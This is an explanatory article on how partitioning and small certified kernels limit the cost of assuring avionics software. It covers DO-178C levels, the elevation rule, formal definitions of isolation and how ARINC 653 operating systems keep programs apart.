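# Partitioning and small certified cores: limiting the cost of assuring safety-critical software

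## Why does one critical function raise the cost of all the software around it?

Partitioning runs several programs on one computer so that a fault in any of them cannot disturb the others. Aircraft makers use it because one computer on an airliner may run both software that keeps the aircraft flying and software that only stores records for the maintenance crew. Before any of this software may fly, its developer has to show a regulator evidence that it works. Engineers use the word assurance for both this evidence and the work of producing it. Programs that could do more harm need more assurance, and assurance for the most dangerous ones is expensive. Partitioning lets a developer confine the most expensive work to a certified core, the part of the system that must meet the highest standard because everything else relies on it.

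### Assurance levels in aviation

In civil aviation, the grades of assurance come from DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA published this guideline in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as a way to show compliance and expects an applicant who uses it to meet every objective for the software's level.

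The software level comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. For each function, such as flight control or fuel management, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), a survey by a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes the five categories of failure condition that American regulations use to classify the answers. Each category has its own software level.

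| Level | Worst failure condition | Meaning | Tolerable rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, or severe-major | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to do its work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin and more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
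| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | no comparable limit | 26 |
| E | No effect | No bearing on safety | none | 0 |

Rushby gives a simple derivation of the figure 10⁻⁹, one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total, and that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, or 100 in all. If no such condition is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹, per hour. Regulators have kept this number even though modern fleets are larger and fly more.

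Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing alone, since one computer would need more than 100,000 years to run for a billion hours. DO-178C instead requires evidence that the software correctly implements its requirements, with more evidence at higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because more evidence of correctness is not obviously evidence of a lower failure rate. One answer, which builds on work by the reliability researchers Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood, is that extra assurance raises the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. On this view, a Level A program and a Level D program might be identical line for line, but the developer of the Level A program has paid for better grounds to believe that it contains no dangerous mistake.

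The cost comes from objectives, which are statements that the developer must back with evidence, for instance that the software's requirements comply with those of the aircraft system around it. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA paper on the reasoning behind DO-178C, gives 71, 69, 63 and 26 objectives for Levels A to D. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives the more usual 62 for Level C. The later *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists seven objectives that Level B adds to Level C, six on verifiability and on compatibility with the target computer and one on test coverage. Subtracting these from the 69 for Level B gives 62. Counts of 66, 65, 57 and 28 refer to DO-178B, the 1992 edition.

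The largest step is from D to C. At Level D the developer must plan the work, control versions, and show that the software's top-level requirements are sound and that the finished program meets them. At Level C the developer must also verify everything in between, namely the detailed requirements from which programmers work, the architecture and the source code, and must run tests that execute every statement in the program.

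Level B adds only seven objectives and Level A two more, but counting objectives underestimates the added work. According to Holloway and Graydon, a developer at Level B must also meet 12 objectives from the lower levels "with independence", which means that someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The tests also become more demanding. Suppose an instruction opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is running. A single test with both conditions true executes the instruction, which is enough for Level C. For Level B, the developer adds a test in which the combined condition is false. For Level A, the developer needs three tests (both true, only the pressure high, only the pump running) to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Rushby points out that the developer has to derive such tests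 from the requirements, so the requirements need almost as much detail as the code.

### The elevation rule

Each objective applies to all the software at its level, so the cost grows with both the level and the amount of code. The cost therefore depends on which programs count as Level A, and a program's own function does not alone determine whether it does.

A computer might run both the flight controls, at Level A, and a maintenance log whose own failure would be minor at worst. A fault in the log may overwrite the flight controls' data, occupy the processor for so long that the flight controls fail to act in time, or send a stray command to the motor that moves a control surface. Each of these has a catastrophic result. Even perfect flight-control code cannot prevent this, because the fault takes away the data or processor time that the code depends on.

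The log's worst failure is therefore as severe as the worst failure of anything it can corrupt, so its developer must assure it to Level A even though its code has not changed. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, derives this elevation rule from the possibility that faults will spread between programs. If engineers can rule out a fault spreading from a less critical program to a more critical one, they can judge each program's criticality on its own.

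DO-178C has the same rule, worded as a permission. Nordhoff and Blasum (2017), in *Ease Standard Compliance by Technical Means via MILS*, quote its statement that "only partitioned software components can be assigned individual software levels". Both work for SYSGO, which sells a partitioning operating system, so they have an interest in the point, but the wording is the guideline's own. They find a similar provision in IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, which requires developers to show adequate independence between functions before treating them at different levels. According to *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022), a review of research on computers that host software of several levels, developers without protection between components would have to engineer every component to the strictest standard present, with a potentially massive increase in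 cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that the flight controls take 10,000 lines of code and the maintenance software takes 90,000. Without isolation, the developer must meet 71 objectives for all 100,000 lines. With isolation, the developer must meet 71 objectives for the flight controls and the software that does the isolating, but only 26 for the maintenance software.

The rule also affects what engineers choose to build. Rushby's 1999 example is the autopilot. If the software in the autopilot's computer is not partitioned, all of it probably needs Level A, so the designers have a strong reason to leave out anything the autopilot does not strictly need. Some of that restraint is healthy, since less code means fewer places for mistakes. But it also discourages additions that would make the aircraft safer, such as a continuous self-test or messages that only inform the pilot. A self-test whose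 failure could never bring down an aircraft still needs Level A evidence, because it shares a processor with software whose failure could.

### Separate boxes and shared computers

Traditional aircraft designs use separate hardware to limit the spread of faults. In a federated architecture, each function (autopilot, flight management, yaw damping, displays) has its own computer system and exchanges little except data with the others. This separation makes a fault in one computer or its software unlikely to reach another, without any added containment mechanism. Engineers can also design a function to detect and tolerate bad data from its neighbours.

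Separate boxes add their own cost, because each function usually needs several copies of its computer in case the hardware fails. At the time of Rushby's report, primary flight control typically had four or more copies, the autopilot three and flight management two. The major functions of a large transport aircraft could use up to 50 processors, all of which needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. A spare processor in one function could not replace a failed one in another, so a single faulty processor could be enough to prevent take-off.

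Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces the separate boxes with computers and a network that many functions share. This saves hardware but removes the natural barrier between functions. Lukić, Friedrich and Durak, in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics*, describe current practice in the German Aerospace Center's part of the field, where functions of every level from A to D run on the same processing module and the developer has to isolate them by other means.

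Rushby argues that the federated design, though proven, has drawbacks that cheap processors do not remove. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch in separate systems, but a change in either affects both the speed and the path of the aircraft. Without coordination, each system tends to disturb the other. Manufacturers have added operating modes to deal with this, and pilots' confusion over such modes has contributed to fatal crashes. The federated design also does not prevent elevation inside each box, as with the autopilot's self-test. Preventing that requires partitioning within a single processor.

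### What keeps programs apart on one computer

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The operating system starts processes, divides the processor's time among them and manages devices such as sensors and network links. Its innermost part, the kernel, runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls access to memory, processor time and devices. Ordinary processes run without that privilege.

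Memory is the easier resource to protect because the hardware can block improper access. A circuit called the memory management unit checks each memory access by a process against tables set up by the kernel, and blocks any access outside the regions they allow. If the tables are correct, faulty maintenance logging software can overwrite its own data but cannot reach the flight controls' data.

Time is harder to partition. The kernel can give each process a fixed slot and stop it when the slot ends, but engineers must then know that the slot is long enough for the work. They use the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long one run of a program can take on given hardware. Burns and Davis observe that on hardware with predictable behaviour a program has a single true worst case, which engineers typically cannot know with certainty. Engineers estimate it more cautiously at higher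 levels of criticality, so the same code gets a larger time budget if it is critical. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, notes that the compiler, its settings and some hardware features may all affect the figure.

Designers can choose how much software the isolation depends on. Rushby compares two arrangements. In one, partitions sit on top of a full operating system, as ordinary programs do on a desktop computer, and the isolation relies on a great deal of operating-system code. In the other, partitions sit on a minimal kernel, with most operating-system services supplied separately inside each partition, and the isolation relies only on the kernel and the hardware. The choice affects cost because, according to Nordhoff and Blasum, software that separates critical from non-critical components must be as trustworthy as the most critical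 component it separates. The FAA guide applies the same principle to software that users may modify, where the protection around the modifiable software takes the level of the software it protects.

### Isolate, then assure only the core

To limit the cost of assurance, engineers first divide the software so that the functions capable of the worst harm are few and small. They place each group of functions in its own partition, above a kernel small enough to examine thoroughly. They then assure the kernel and the most critical functions to the top level, and everything else to the level warranted by the harm its own failure could cause. The total cost then depends mainly on the size of this core, and the developer can add or change less critical functions without assuring them to the top level.

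The saving depends on isolation that withstands design faults in the hosted programs and covers processor time and devices as well as memory. If a Level D program can still disturb a Level A one by any path, the elevation rule applies again and Level D assurance is no longer enough for the lesser program. DO-178C therefore includes the integrity of partitioning among its objectives even for Level D software, as the breakdown in Holloway and Graydon shows.

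Partitioning also works only if hazards do not cross the boundary. A partition stops a faulty program from damaging its neighbours' memory or taking their time, but it does not stop the program from sending them a wrong number through a permitted channel. The FAA guide therefore tells its engineers to check that a higher-level component can protect itself against erroneous inputs from a lower-level one. Even sound components can work against each other, as the autothrottle and autopilot did although they were in separate boxes. And if the safety assessment misjudges the consequences a program's failure can have, the program carries the wrong level however well the kernel confines it. Holloway, reconstructing the argument behind Level D, calls correct assignment of the level a critical assumption on which the entire argument rests.

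## What exactly must a partition guarantee?

The elevation rule stops applying to a program only when its faults cannot reach more critical software, so engineers need an exact definition of "cannot reach". Rushby first excludes ordinary hardware failure, which threatens a function even on its own computer and which backup copies already cover. Partitioning deals only with the hazard added when functions share a processor, memory or data bus (a communication line that several devices use).

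Partitioning must also guard against some hardware faults. Radiation can flip a bit in a program's own data, but the program would face the same risk on a separate computer. If the flipped bit is in the memory management unit, however, one partition may start writing into another's memory, which could not happen on separate computers.

### The Gold Standard and its Alternative

The main benchmark, which Rushby calls the Gold Standard, is that a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an idealised system would if every partition had its own processor and devices and all messages between partitions travelled on dedicated lines. This helps the designers of a shared computer because it directs their attention to everything the partitions share. It is less useful to programmers, since they cannot run tests on an imaginary system.

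Engineers at the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins proposed a version that refers only to the real computer. Under this version, which Rushby calls the Alternative Gold Standard, software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A program then runs the same way whether the other partitions are full or empty, so the developer of a fuel-management program can load it alone on the real computer and gather the evidence for certification there. Where necessary, small stand-in programs called stubs run in the other partitions to supply the data that the program expects and accept the data that it sends. The evidence remains valid when the real programs are loaded, even if some of them are faulty.

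Being able to reuse evidence about a software component does not mean the component can be approved separately. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, pointed out that regulators certified airplanes as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a software component apart from its use in a particular aircraft.

Certification authorities also distinguish two strengths of protection, which Rushby describes in his slides *Partitioning and Protection*. A component has strict protection from a neighbour if nothing the neighbour does affects the component's operation, and safe protection if nothing the neighbour does affects the component's safety properties. The Alternative requires strict protection. Under safe protection, a neighbour might still slow a program down harmlessly, so testing the program beside empty partitions would no longer show exactly how it runs in service.

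The Alternative, as worded, rules out even intended communication between partitions. An autopilot following a route from the flight-management program must change its behavior when the route changes, so software in another partition affects it. Rushby concludes that the wording needs a qualification that allows intended communication but excludes every other influence, though he does not supply one. The original Gold Standard avoids the problem because its dedicated lines already provide for messages between partitions.

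### Memory and time

Running software on one shared computer instead of separate ones creates two classes of hazard, and Rushby defines a kind of partitioning for each. Spatial partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot change another partition's software or private data, in memory or in transit, and cannot command its private devices. Temporal partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources. This service includes the resource's speed and how often, how promptly, how regularly and for how long a program can use it.

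A system can satisfy the spatial requirement and fail the temporal one. A faulty program that transmits without pause on a shared bus may leave its neighbours' memory intact and still prevent their messages from arriving. Engineers call this babbling, and Rushby treats it as a partitioning problem because the fault would do much less damage if the programs did not share the bus.

Rushby cites Phobos 1, a Soviet probe lost on its way to Mars in 1988, as an example of the spatial hazard. In his account, a keyboard buffer (memory that holds incoming keystrokes) overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

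Other accounts do not support this. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission* traces the loss to a missing digit in commands from the ground, which produced a command that switched off attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. The solar panels slowly turned away from the Sun and the probe lost power. By some accounts in the same history, the operators tried to switch on a gamma-ray instrument but instead started a ground-test program that engineers had not had time to erase before launch. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman quotes a 1989 report in *Science* with much the same story, except that the missing character is a letter. The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)* blames a single wrong character and a lack of safeguards in the flight operating system, and NASA's *Phobos 1* blames a faulty command sequence from Earth.

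None of these sources mentions a buffer overflow, so Phobos 1 is weak evidence that memory faults spread from one function to another. If the test program was responsible, spatial partitioning might not have saved the probe, because a program that tests attitude control needs permission to command the attitude control system.

The loss of NASA's Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 is a better example. According to Scientific American, a mistake with antenna-positioning data also changed the instructions for the two solar panels. A later command then sent one panel beyond its range. The software treated the panel as jammed and turned the spacecraft so that one of its batteries faced the Sun. It then treated the battery's heat as a sign of full charge and stopped charging it. The original error came from the ground, so a barrier between the two functions would have helped only if it also checked data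 from Earth.

### Noninterference

Computer security researchers had already worked on how to show that one program has no effect on another. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition called noninterference. One program does not interfere with a second if, in every possible sequence of instructions from several programs, deleting the first program's instructions leaves the second program's outputs unchanged. In the security setting, the first program handles secrets and the second belongs to someone with no right to see them.

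*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998), a report for NASA, gives the example of two programs that each read a sensor, add one, store the result and send the stored value to an actuator, a device that moves something. By mistake, both programs store the result in the same memory location.

1. Program 1 reads 7 from its sensor and stores 8.
2. Program 2 reads 12 from its sensor and stores 13.
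3. Program 1 sends the stored value to its actuator.

The actuator receives 13. Without step 2 it would receive 8, so Program 2 interferes with Program 1. If the programs had separate memory locations, the actuator would receive 8 with or without step 2. The actuator also receives 8 if Program 1 finishes before Program 2 starts, so a test that used only this order would miss the mistake. The definition therefore has to cover every sequence of steps.

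Noninterference is too strict for aircraft, for the same reason the Alternative's wording fails. Partitions send each other messages on purpose, and they can also influence each other through devices outside the computer. Di Vito considered adding exemptions for permitted communication but judged that these might allow too much. Rushby points out that once the rules permit program A to influence program B, noninterference no longer distinguishes an agreed message from damage to B's private data. Designers can add a third component for the message buffer, permit influence from A to the buffer and from the buffer to B, and forbid it from A to B directly. Rushby thinks this captures some of what partitioning needs but finds the extra component artificial.

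### Di Vito's model

Di Vito keeps the idea of deletion but uses it to compare the shared computer with a federated system. Let *C* be the list of commands from all the programs, in the order in which the shared computer executes them, and let *D(C)* be the list of results. The function *P* takes either list and keeps only the entries that belong to one program, *a*. Partitioning then requires that, for every program *a*:

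*P(D(C), a) = D(P(C, a))*

You get the left side by running everything together and then picking out *a*'s results, and the right side by picking out *a*'s commands first and running them on a computer that does nothing else. If the two sides are equal, program *a* computes the same results on the shared computer as it would alone. In the example above, with reading, adding and sending as separate commands, the left side for Program 1 is 7, 8, 13 and the right side is 7, 8, 8.

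The right side fits both of Rushby's standards because it describes a program with its own processor, as in the Gold Standard, and also a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, as in the Alternative. This agrees with Rushby's remark that, for functions that do not communicate, each standard could be defined in terms of the other.

Di Vito then proves that the equation holds whenever the commands obey the system's rules on access to memory. In the simplest design, each memory location belongs permanently to one program, and a program's commands may read and write only its own locations. The proof compares the shared run with the run in which *a* is alone:

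- At the start, *a*'s locations have the same contents in both runs.
- A command of *a* depends only on the locations it reads. If these match, it produces the same result in both runs, and *a*'s locations still match afterwards.
- A command of any other program changes none of *a*'s locations.

The match therefore holds to the end of any list of commands, however the programs interleave. Di Vito machine-checked the proof with PVS, a verification tool from SRI International, and did the same for two more realistic designs, one in which programs take turns using some resources and one in which partitions communicate. A separate model covers interference that might arise inside the kernel as it passes messages.

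The model covers space only. If another program delayed one of *a*'s commands by a second, the list of results would not change, so the equation would still hold, although the aircraft might be in danger. The proofs also concern simplified designs. Di Vito notes that the model's commands may not correspond exactly to a real processor's instructions, some of which the processor can interrupt midway. The theorem assumes that the kernel enforces the access rules, and engineers have to show separately that each real kernel does so.

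### Safety isolation and security isolation

Partitioning borrows from security, but each permits things that the other forbids. For example, when the kernel switches from one program to another, the first program's values are still in the registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. If the incoming program is resuming unfinished work, the kernel must restore its registers exactly. But some systems restart each program from a fixed entry point every time. The developer can then write the program to assume nothing about the initial contents of certain registers, and the kernel saves time by leaving the old values there. Rushby accepts this for safety because the old values cannot change the program's results. A secure system cannot allow it, because the incoming program could read those values and they might be secret.

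The same reasoning applies to a scratchpad, an area of memory for temporary values that two programs use in turn. Sharing it is safe if both programs restart each time they run and neither relies on what it finds there. If programs resume partway through, one could interrupt the other and overwrite its temporary values, leaving it to continue with the wrong ones.

The difference arises because security designers assume any program may be hostile, including the one that receives leftover data. Safety designers must contain a faulty program, but they can trust a sound one to ignore data it has no reason to use.

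Safety has stricter timing requirements than security. A program can leak a secret by varying how long it occupies the processor while another program measures the delay. Security designers often tolerate such a leak if they can slow it, typically to less than 10 bits per second, for example by adding random delays or making clocks less precise. On an aircraft, random delays would be worse than the leak because they make the system less predictable. Under Rushby's definition, a partition fails if one program can alter another's timing at all.

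### Partitions between functions of equal level

Rushby advises against letting two functions share a computer without partitions, even if both have Level A software. Some engineers have suggested this arrangement, for which the elevation rule adds no cost. Rushby objects partly because aircraft safety assessments assume that failures are independent wherever a combination of them could be catastrophic. A fault in the autothrottle is serious, but engineers design the aircraft to survive it as long as other functions keep working. If that fault can spread to the automatic landing function, the two failures are no longer independent.

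Designers who put two functions on one processor must already allow for losing both, since both stop if the processor fails. But a fault that spreads from one function to the other may well make it do the wrong thing, which is often more dangerous than stopping. Functions on separate processors may also share a bus, and faults that spread this way are easier to overlook.

Programs assured to Level A still need partitions. A program can overwrite another program's memory and still work correctly itself, so tests of its own function may miss the problem. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is also much harder than showing that it does its job. Developers who assured each program separately may never have considered how the programs could affect each other when they share a computer.

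## How does an ARINC 653 operating system keep programs apart?

Avionics makers commonly provide partitioning through an operating system that follows ARINC 653, a specification from Aeronautical Radio, Inc. The specification describes how partitions share a processor and which services a program may request. In *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a research report for the FAA, Krodel (2004) divides such a system into two layers. A module operating system shares the computer among the partitions, and a partition operating system inside each partition runs that partition's processes. The module operating system is always part of the kernel.

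### The repeating schedule

The kernel allocates processor time by a fixed timetable, the major frame, which repeats for as long as the computer runs. Engineers divide the frame into windows and give each window to one partition. According to Lukić and colleagues, a partition's windows are defined by how long each one lasts, when the first one starts (the offset) and how often they recur (the period). The frame's length must be a whole multiple of the period.

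Suppose, for illustration, that three partitions share a frame of 100 milliseconds (ms):

| Partition | Level | Duration | Offset | Period | Windows in each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controls | A | 20 ms | 0 ms | 50 ms | 0–20 and 50–70 ms |
| Flight management | C | 30 ms | 20 ms | 100 ms | 20–50 ms |
| Maintenance log | D | 30 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms | 70–100 ms |

At the end of each window, a hardware timer interrupts the running program and the processor enters the kernel. The kernel saves the program's state, finds the next partition in the timetable, resets the timer and starts that partition. Only the clock determines which partition runs, so a partition cannot gain time by having more work to do.

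A second scheduler then divides the window among the partition's own processes. ARINC 653 calls for pre-emption by priority, in which the most urgent ready process interrupts any less urgent one. The flight-control partition might run its control calculations at high priority and a self-test in whatever time is left. Badly set priorities affect only the processes in that partition.

The second scheduler works only while its partition has the processor. The kernel stores timer events that fall outside the partition's windows and delivers them when the next window opens, so time appears to advance in bursts inside the partition. If a programmer sets a process in the maintenance log to run every 50 ms, it still gets the processor only once in each 100 ms frame.

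### A Level D program that loops for ever

Suppose that a fault sends the maintenance log into an endless loop 80 ms into a frame.

1. From 80 to 100 ms the log loops in its own window, when no other partition is due to run.
2. At 100 ms the timer interrupts it. The log cannot prevent this, because the instructions that block interrupts or reset the timer work only in privileged mode.
3. The kernel saves the state of the log and starts the flight controls on schedule.
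4. At 170 ms the log gets its next window and carries on looping until 200 ms.

This can continue for the rest of the flight. The log produces nothing useful, but the other two partitions keep all their windows.

If the programmer gave the looping process a deadline and the process misses it, the health monitor, the part of the operating system that handles errors, carries out a response that engineers chose before flight, such as recording the error, restarting the process or stopping the partition. Krodel explains that the code that handles a partition's error runs in that partition's own window, so recovery from the log's fault takes no time from the flight controls. But if engineers had chosen to reset the whole computer after any error in the log, a Level D fault would stop the Level A program.

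### What the fixed windows cost in delay

Suppose that the flight controls read the position of the pilot's stick at the start of each window and send a command to the control surface by the end of it. In the worst case, the pilot moves the stick just after the program has read it at 0 ms. The program next reads the stick at 50 ms and may not send the command until 70 ms. If *T* is the period and *W* the length of the window, the worst-case delay inside the computer is

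*T* + *W* = 50 + 20 = 70 ms.

The same 40 ms of processor time in a single window per frame would give a delay of 100 + 40 = 140 ms. Four 10 ms windows would reduce the delay to 25 + 10 = 35 ms, but the other partitions would have to run in the gaps between them, so the kernel would switch partitions eight times per frame instead of four. If engineers reserve 0.5 ms for each switch, the reserve grows from 2 ms to 4 ms per frame.

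The delay is the same even when the other partitions have no work to do. If the log finishes at 75 ms, the processor is idle until 100 ms unless the system uses that time for background work. Running background work there makes the timing harder to analyse.

### Memory tables that only the kernel can change

The kernel keeps a separate set of memory tables for each partition and switches to the right one at the start of each window. Programs run without the kernel's privilege, so they cannot alter the tables. A program requests a kernel service by executing a special instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to the kernel's code, which checks the request.

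Software written for a separate computer may always have run in privileged mode. Krodel warns that such software can contain privileged instructions on paths that tests seldom reach, and that the program will fail when it reaches one inside a partition. Engineers therefore have to search the machine code for these instructions.

Krodel also advises setting the memory tables before any application starts and not changing them afterwards. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov write in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) that many ARINC 653 systems build their tables as they start up, and some may rebuild them while programs are running. They instead compute the tables before the system starts, so the tables can be kept in read-only memory.

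Their method also makes timing more predictable. Some processors can hold only a limited number of memory mappings at once. A general-purpose operating system loads a missing mapping when a program needs it, which interrupts the program at moments that are hard to predict. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov load all of a partition's mappings at the start of its window, but this works only if they all fit. The smallest processor they discuss holds 16 mappings, and the code and data of the kernel and the program take at least four. In the projects they describe, the remaining 12 were enough.

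### Services and messages

Programs request services through a standard set of calls, the Application Executive (APEX). Lukić and colleagues count 57 services, of which 22 handle communication within a partition, 14 manage processes and 11 handle communication between partitions. The other 10 cover time, health monitoring and the state of the partition.

Partitions exchange messages through ports, and ARINC 653 defines two kinds. A sampling port keeps only the latest value and can serve several readers, which suits a measurement such as airspeed. A queuing port stores messages in order for a single receiver and loses none unless the queue is full, which suits a list of faults. Both kinds carry messages in one direction, and programs cannot change the sender or the receiver while the system is running. If the integrator has defined no channel from the maintenance log to the flight controls,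 the kernel blocks any message sent that way and reports the error to the health monitor.

A fault in one program can still affect another through an allowed channel. Suppose the flight controls send fault messages to the log through a queuing port. Once the log starts looping, it stops reading the messages and the queue fills up. If the flight controls wait for space, the Level D log has stalled the Level A flight controls without breaking any rule. ARINC 653 lets the sender limit its wait, but the programmer has to use the limit and decide what the program does when it expires.

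The way the kernel moves messages also affects isolation. It can copy each message into its own buffer and then to the receiver, so neither partition touches the other's memory. For large messages, some systems save time by mapping the same area of memory into each partition in turn. Krodel advises scrutinizing this method carefully because it changes the memory tables during operation.

### The configuration file

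Configuration data, commonly stored in XML (a structured text format), defines the windows, memory regions, ports and error responses. The system integrator, who combines the programs on one computer, prepares this data with the developers of each program. A tool then converts it into the form the kernel uses.

The kernel enforces this configuration data even when it is wrong. If a wrong digit makes the log's memory region overlap that of the flight controls, even a kernel with no faults will let the log overwrite the flight controls' data. The configuration is therefore part of the certified core. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular for public comment, assigns configuration data the same software level as the component that uses it, which is Level A for this kernel.

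Under the FAA draft, a tool that handles the data needs its own approval, called qualification, if it could introduce an error or miss one and nothing else would catch the mistake. Of the five grades of qualification, a tool that generates part of a Level A system needs the strictest, while a tool that only checks the result needs one of the two least strict. This favours generating the file with an unqualified tool and checking it with a separate, simpler one that is qualified. Krodel had already recommended a check of the memory tables that shares no code with the software that builds them.

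Lukić and colleagues published a method for producing the file automatically in 2025. The engineer draws a model of the computer and its partitions in a commercial design tool, and a script writes the configuration from it. The team draws on earlier research for three checks:

- Every partition runs in its own window, without overlap, and the windows fit the major frame.
- Every segment of memory belongs to only one partition.
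- The configuration covers recovery from faults in a process, in a partition and in the module as a whole.

These checks would catch the overlapping memory regions but would not catch a consistent file with wrong values, such as one that gives the flight controls 12 ms when their worst-case execution time is 18 ms. The team demonstrated the method on dummy versions of five typical avionics applications, so the work shows that a model can produce the file, but not whether the windows would suit real software.

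### How much of the operating system must reach Level A

ARINC 653 leaves vendors free to use either of the structures that Rushby compared, a full operating system or a minimal kernel beneath the partitions. Some put both layers in the kernel. Others keep only the module operating system there and place a partition operating system inside each partition. The choice decides how much code needs Level A assurance:

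| Software | Everything in the kernel | Minimal kernel, services in each partition |
|---|---|---|
| Partition switching, memory tables, interrupts and message copying | A | A |
| Low-level code for the particular circuit board | A | A |
| Configuration data | A | A |
| Process scheduling and other services for the flight controls | A | A |
| The same services for flight management | A | C |
| The same services for the maintenance log | A | D |

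Everything in the kernel must meet Level A because code in privileged mode can change the memory tables or the timer. A mistake in a kernel service that only the maintenance log uses could therefore make the flight controls fail. If that service runs inside the log's partition instead, the same mistake harms only the log.

The saving from a minimal kernel depends on how many of the operating system's services the Level A program uses. Suppose that the kernel needs 5,000 lines, the other services take 40,000, and the Level A flight controls use only 6,000 of those. If all the services are in the kernel, 45,000 lines need Level A evidence, but with a minimal kernel only 11,000 do. If the flight controls use every service, a minimal kernel saves nothing, because the copy of the services in their partition must be as trustworthy as the program that relies on it.

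A minimal kernel also lets a program call services inside its partition as ordinary functions, without a mode switch, and lets a partition hold an entirely different operating system. Kernels built to host complete operating systems are called hypervisors. *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2021) reports that hypervisors that fix their resources in advance are usually smaller and so easier to test and certify.

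Device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as network links, are harder to place. A driver in the kernel responds quickly but adds to the Level A code. Developers can replace a driver in a partition without submitting the operating system for approval again. But a driver entirely in a partition must check its device at intervals, and only during its own windows, which adds delay.

### Why compliance does not establish robust partitioning

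ARINC 653 defines the services that programs can use and how those services behave, but not how to build the isolation underneath. Rapita Systems quotes the specification's warning: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) defines robust partitioning as isolation in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. An operating system could implement all 57 calls correctly and still let one partition disturb another through hardware that the calls don't cover.

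One such path is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In the example schedule, the flight controls run straight after the maintenance log. If the log suddenly processes a large amount of data, it fills the cache, and the flight controls have to reload their data from slower memory. Krodel describes a case where this makes a program miss its deadline even though it always finished in time during testing.

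Engineers can allow for the worst case by timing the flight controls with none of their data in the cache, or the kernel can clear the cache at each switch. But in some cache modes the kernel must first write changed data back to main memory, and the time this takes depends on how much changed data the log left in the cache.

Direct memory access, which lets a device copy data without the processor's involvement, is another way one partition can interfere with another. If the log starts a large copy 99 ms into the frame, the copy can continue into the flight controls' window and slow their access to memory, as Rapita Systems points out. The processor's memory management unit does not check these transfers, so one with a wrong address could overwrite another partition's data. Certification evidence therefore has to show which partitions can start transfers, how the system limits their length,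 and what prevents them from reaching other partitions' memory, such as a separate protection unit for devices.

Interrupts from devices take time from whichever partition is running. Suppose the kernel needs 20 microseconds to handle each one. A network device that sends 1,000 interrupts a second takes 0.4 ms from each 20 ms window of the flight controls. If a fault raises the rate to 10,000 a second, the device takes 4 ms, a fifth of the window. ARINC 653 recommends that drivers check devices at intervals instead, but Krodel notes that some systems use interrupts anyway. Their engineers have to limit the interrupt rate and include the lost time in the worst-case execution time.

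EASA also expects the integrator to verify that all the hosted applications together stay within the platform's usage domain, the full set of conditions under which the platform's guarantees hold. DO-297, the guidance for shared avionics computers, divides this work between the suppliers and the integrator.

Engineers can test the isolation directly by replacing the maintenance log with a program that loops, fills the cache, writes to forbidden addresses and floods its ports, then measuring whether the flight controls still start on time and finish within their window. Krodel reports that one company ran a stress-test plan on a commercial operating system it had adapted for partitioning. The tests found no faults. While preparing them, however, the engineers discovered an obscure way for a program's stack, its working memory for function calls, to overflow, and they changed the memory layout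 so that the hardware would detect the overflow. They also found that some of the registers defining the memory boundaries had no error detection, so radiation could alter a boundary unnoticed. Software tests of this kind would be unlikely to reveal that weakness.

Evaluators have no agreed list of what to test when checking that partitions are isolated. Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022) argue in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* that the standards set general requirements but give evaluators no precise guidance. They find that the usual methods, such as manual tests, deliberately injected faults and random inputs, each cover only some of the isolation mechanisms, while formal verification is effective but expensive. Rapita Systems, which sells timing analysis for this purpose, nevertheless says that assurance is largely a solved problem on a single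 processor core but much harder when several cores run at once.

Researchers have had trouble examining these questions independently because the leading commercial systems are closed. Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes (2026), in *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel*, are adapting a small open-source kernel for such research. So far they have added calls for managing partitions and given each partition its own memory area. On an emulated processor, the new calls added no measurable delay once programs were running, but setting up a partition took about 1.4 ms longer than setting up an ordinary task.

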